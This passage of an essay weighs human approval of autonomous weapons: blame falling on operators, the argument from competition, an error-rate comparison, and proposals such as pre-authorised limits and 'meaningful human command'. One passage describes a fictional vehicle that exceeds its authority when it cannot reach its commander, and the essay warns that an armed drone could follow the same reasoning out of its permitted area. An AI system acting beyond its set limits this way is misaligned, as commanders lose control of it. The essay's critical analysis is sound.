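Human approval can also harm the person who gives it. Madeleine Elish, an American researcher, coined the term "moral crumple zone" for an operator who takes the blame for a system they barely control. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, though here a person takes the damage, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. The legal scholars quoted by DiNapoli call the habit underlying this pattern "slap a human in it". Filler describes the same pattern in armed forces, where senior leaders can claim they lacked knowledge or control, so blame moves down to the operator.

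The officer in the Patriot F-18 case was nearly in this position. An Army board recommended a reprimand, although the Army had trained its crews to trust the software.

Blaming operators for decisions they had no time to consider is unfair, but that alone does not justify automation. An organisation can either remove the operator's role or give the operator real control, and the time available largely determines which is possible. If a decision must be made within two seconds, the organisation should stop recording an approval that nobody could have considered, and hold the officer who set the machine's limits responsible. If the target is a building, the organisation can give the reviewer an hour, a recent photograph and the authority to refuse. Removing that reviewer would spare one person from unfair blame but leave the people in the building with less protection.

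### The argument from competition

Many people who would prefer human control expect competition to end it. Sparrow argued in 2007 that weapons keep getting faster, so a crew's survival will often depend on decisions that must be made faster than a person can make them. He added that the enemy can attack the radio link between the person and the weapon. Weapons that need human oversight would then lose to weapons that do not, and once one country had weapons that work without oversight, every other country would have a strong reason to follow. DiNapoli reports that Craig Martell, then the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in 2024 that he no longer thought people could stay in the loop for all such decisions.

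The conclusion follows only if speed decides the contest, human approval is the slowest step, and the faster system is accurate enough.

Speed decides some contests, such as when a ship defends itself against a fast missile or an intruder moves quickly through a computer network. It matters much less when one side chooses when to begin. The United States picked the date of its first strikes on Iran, so faster enemy software did not limit the time it had to check fixed targets. Speed also matters less to a force that can survive the first attack, which is why missile submarines let a president wait.

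Human approval often takes up only a small part of the time between a request and a strike. One Ukrainian drone team needed about 15 minutes, so cutting a 20-second approval would have saved about 2 per cent. When there are too many targets to review, an army can add staff. At the American pace in Iran of about 340 targets a day, some 43 reviewers working eight-hour shifts could have spent an hour on each target. More staff would not help against a single fast missile, however, and in a well-connected system the review may take up most of the loop's time.

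The last premise is the weakest. ARI observes that autonomy is most useful in conditions such as high speed and broken communications, where its errors are also most dangerous and people are least able to correct them. Suppose an automatic system attacks 100 targets an hour and gets 10 per cent wrong, while a supervised one attacks 40 and gets 2 per cent wrong. Each hour, the automatic system hits 90 correct targets and 10 wrong ones, while the supervised system averages 39.2 correct and 0.8 wrong. If a mistake does as much harm as a correct attack does good, the automatic system is well ahead, but the supervised system is better once a mistake does more than about 5.5 times as much harm. Shooting down a friendly jet or bombing a school could easily do that much, even leaving aside the law.

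The argument is therefore sound for missile defence, where armies accepted it decades ago, but much weaker for choosing targets on land. Rivals can also agree not to compete. Simpson and Müller cite the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines as evidence that states can give up a useful weapon. But the United States, Russia and China never joined it, and Finland, Poland and the Baltic states have since left because of the threat from Russia. Such agreements are possible but hard to keep when a country feels in danger.

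### Positions in between

Most practical proposals fall between requiring human approval for every action and requiring none. With pre-authorised limits, a person makes the decision earlier. Filler argues that a commander who authorises attacks on certain kinds of target within set bounds delegates the execution but remains responsible. That holds only while the commander's knowledge is current. An officer who lets a drone attack radar trucks in one valley for an hour can find out beforehand who lives there. After a week, refugees may have moved in, and the original decision would not have taken them into account.

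#### Meaningful human command

In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) propose replacing the idea of meaningful human control with one based on mission command, which many Western armies use. Under mission command, a commander states the purpose of a mission, the desired result and the acceptable risk, and lets subordinates decide how to achieve that result. They would treat a capable machine in a similar way. They argue that control requires a constant link to the machine and gives up the speed that justified building it. The term "meaningful human command" comes from a 2023 paper by Devitt, who modelled her version on the advance directives that patients write about their medical care.

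A fictional driverless vehicle carrying a wounded soldier to hospital illustrates the idea. The commander chooses one of three routes and tells the vehicle to report back with a recommendation if a detour would add more than 5 per cent to the journey. A fallen tree forces a detour that adds 7 per cent. The vehicle sends a request for guidance, but the message does not get through, so it takes the detour anyway. The commander approves the detour afterwards, and the soldier reaches the hospital.

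The story shows why an army might want such a machine and how it could be dangerous. The vehicle exceeded its authority when nobody could stop it. That was sensible on a rescue mission, where waiting might have killed the patient, but an armed drone using the same reasoning could follow a truck out of its permitted area because its commander wanted trucks destroyed. The Pentagon's directive instead requires a weapon that cannot stay within its limits to stop or request human input. Hepworth and colleagues also accept that mutual trust, one of the foundations of mission command, does not apply to machines. A human subordinate can be punished for exceeding an order, but Sparrow's question of who answers for the machine remains.

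#### Approval for acts that nobody can undo

Another approach is to require human approval only for irreversible actions. Software can then isolate a laptop or disconnect a power line at once, and reviewers can concentrate on decisions such as whether to strike a building. This would work well in most networks and control rooms. But some irreversible actions are also urgent, and a strict rule would leave a ship undefended against a missile. These cases need a narrow exception. For example, the ship might be allowed to fire automatically only at fast, low-flying objects and only when no airliner is due.

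#### More time to decide

Designers can also lengthen the decision window, whereas ARI's proposed five-second minimum only reserves part of the existing window for a person. A radar aircraft that detects a missile earlier gives people more time, as does an extra barrier between an intruder and a hospital's records. Better protected communications would let a president wait for confirmation of an attack. These measures can cost far more than adding an approval button, and an enemy with faster missiles can reduce the time gained. But they help with most of the problems in this debate, because a reviewer with more time can catch more errors and can more fairly be held responsible for the result.
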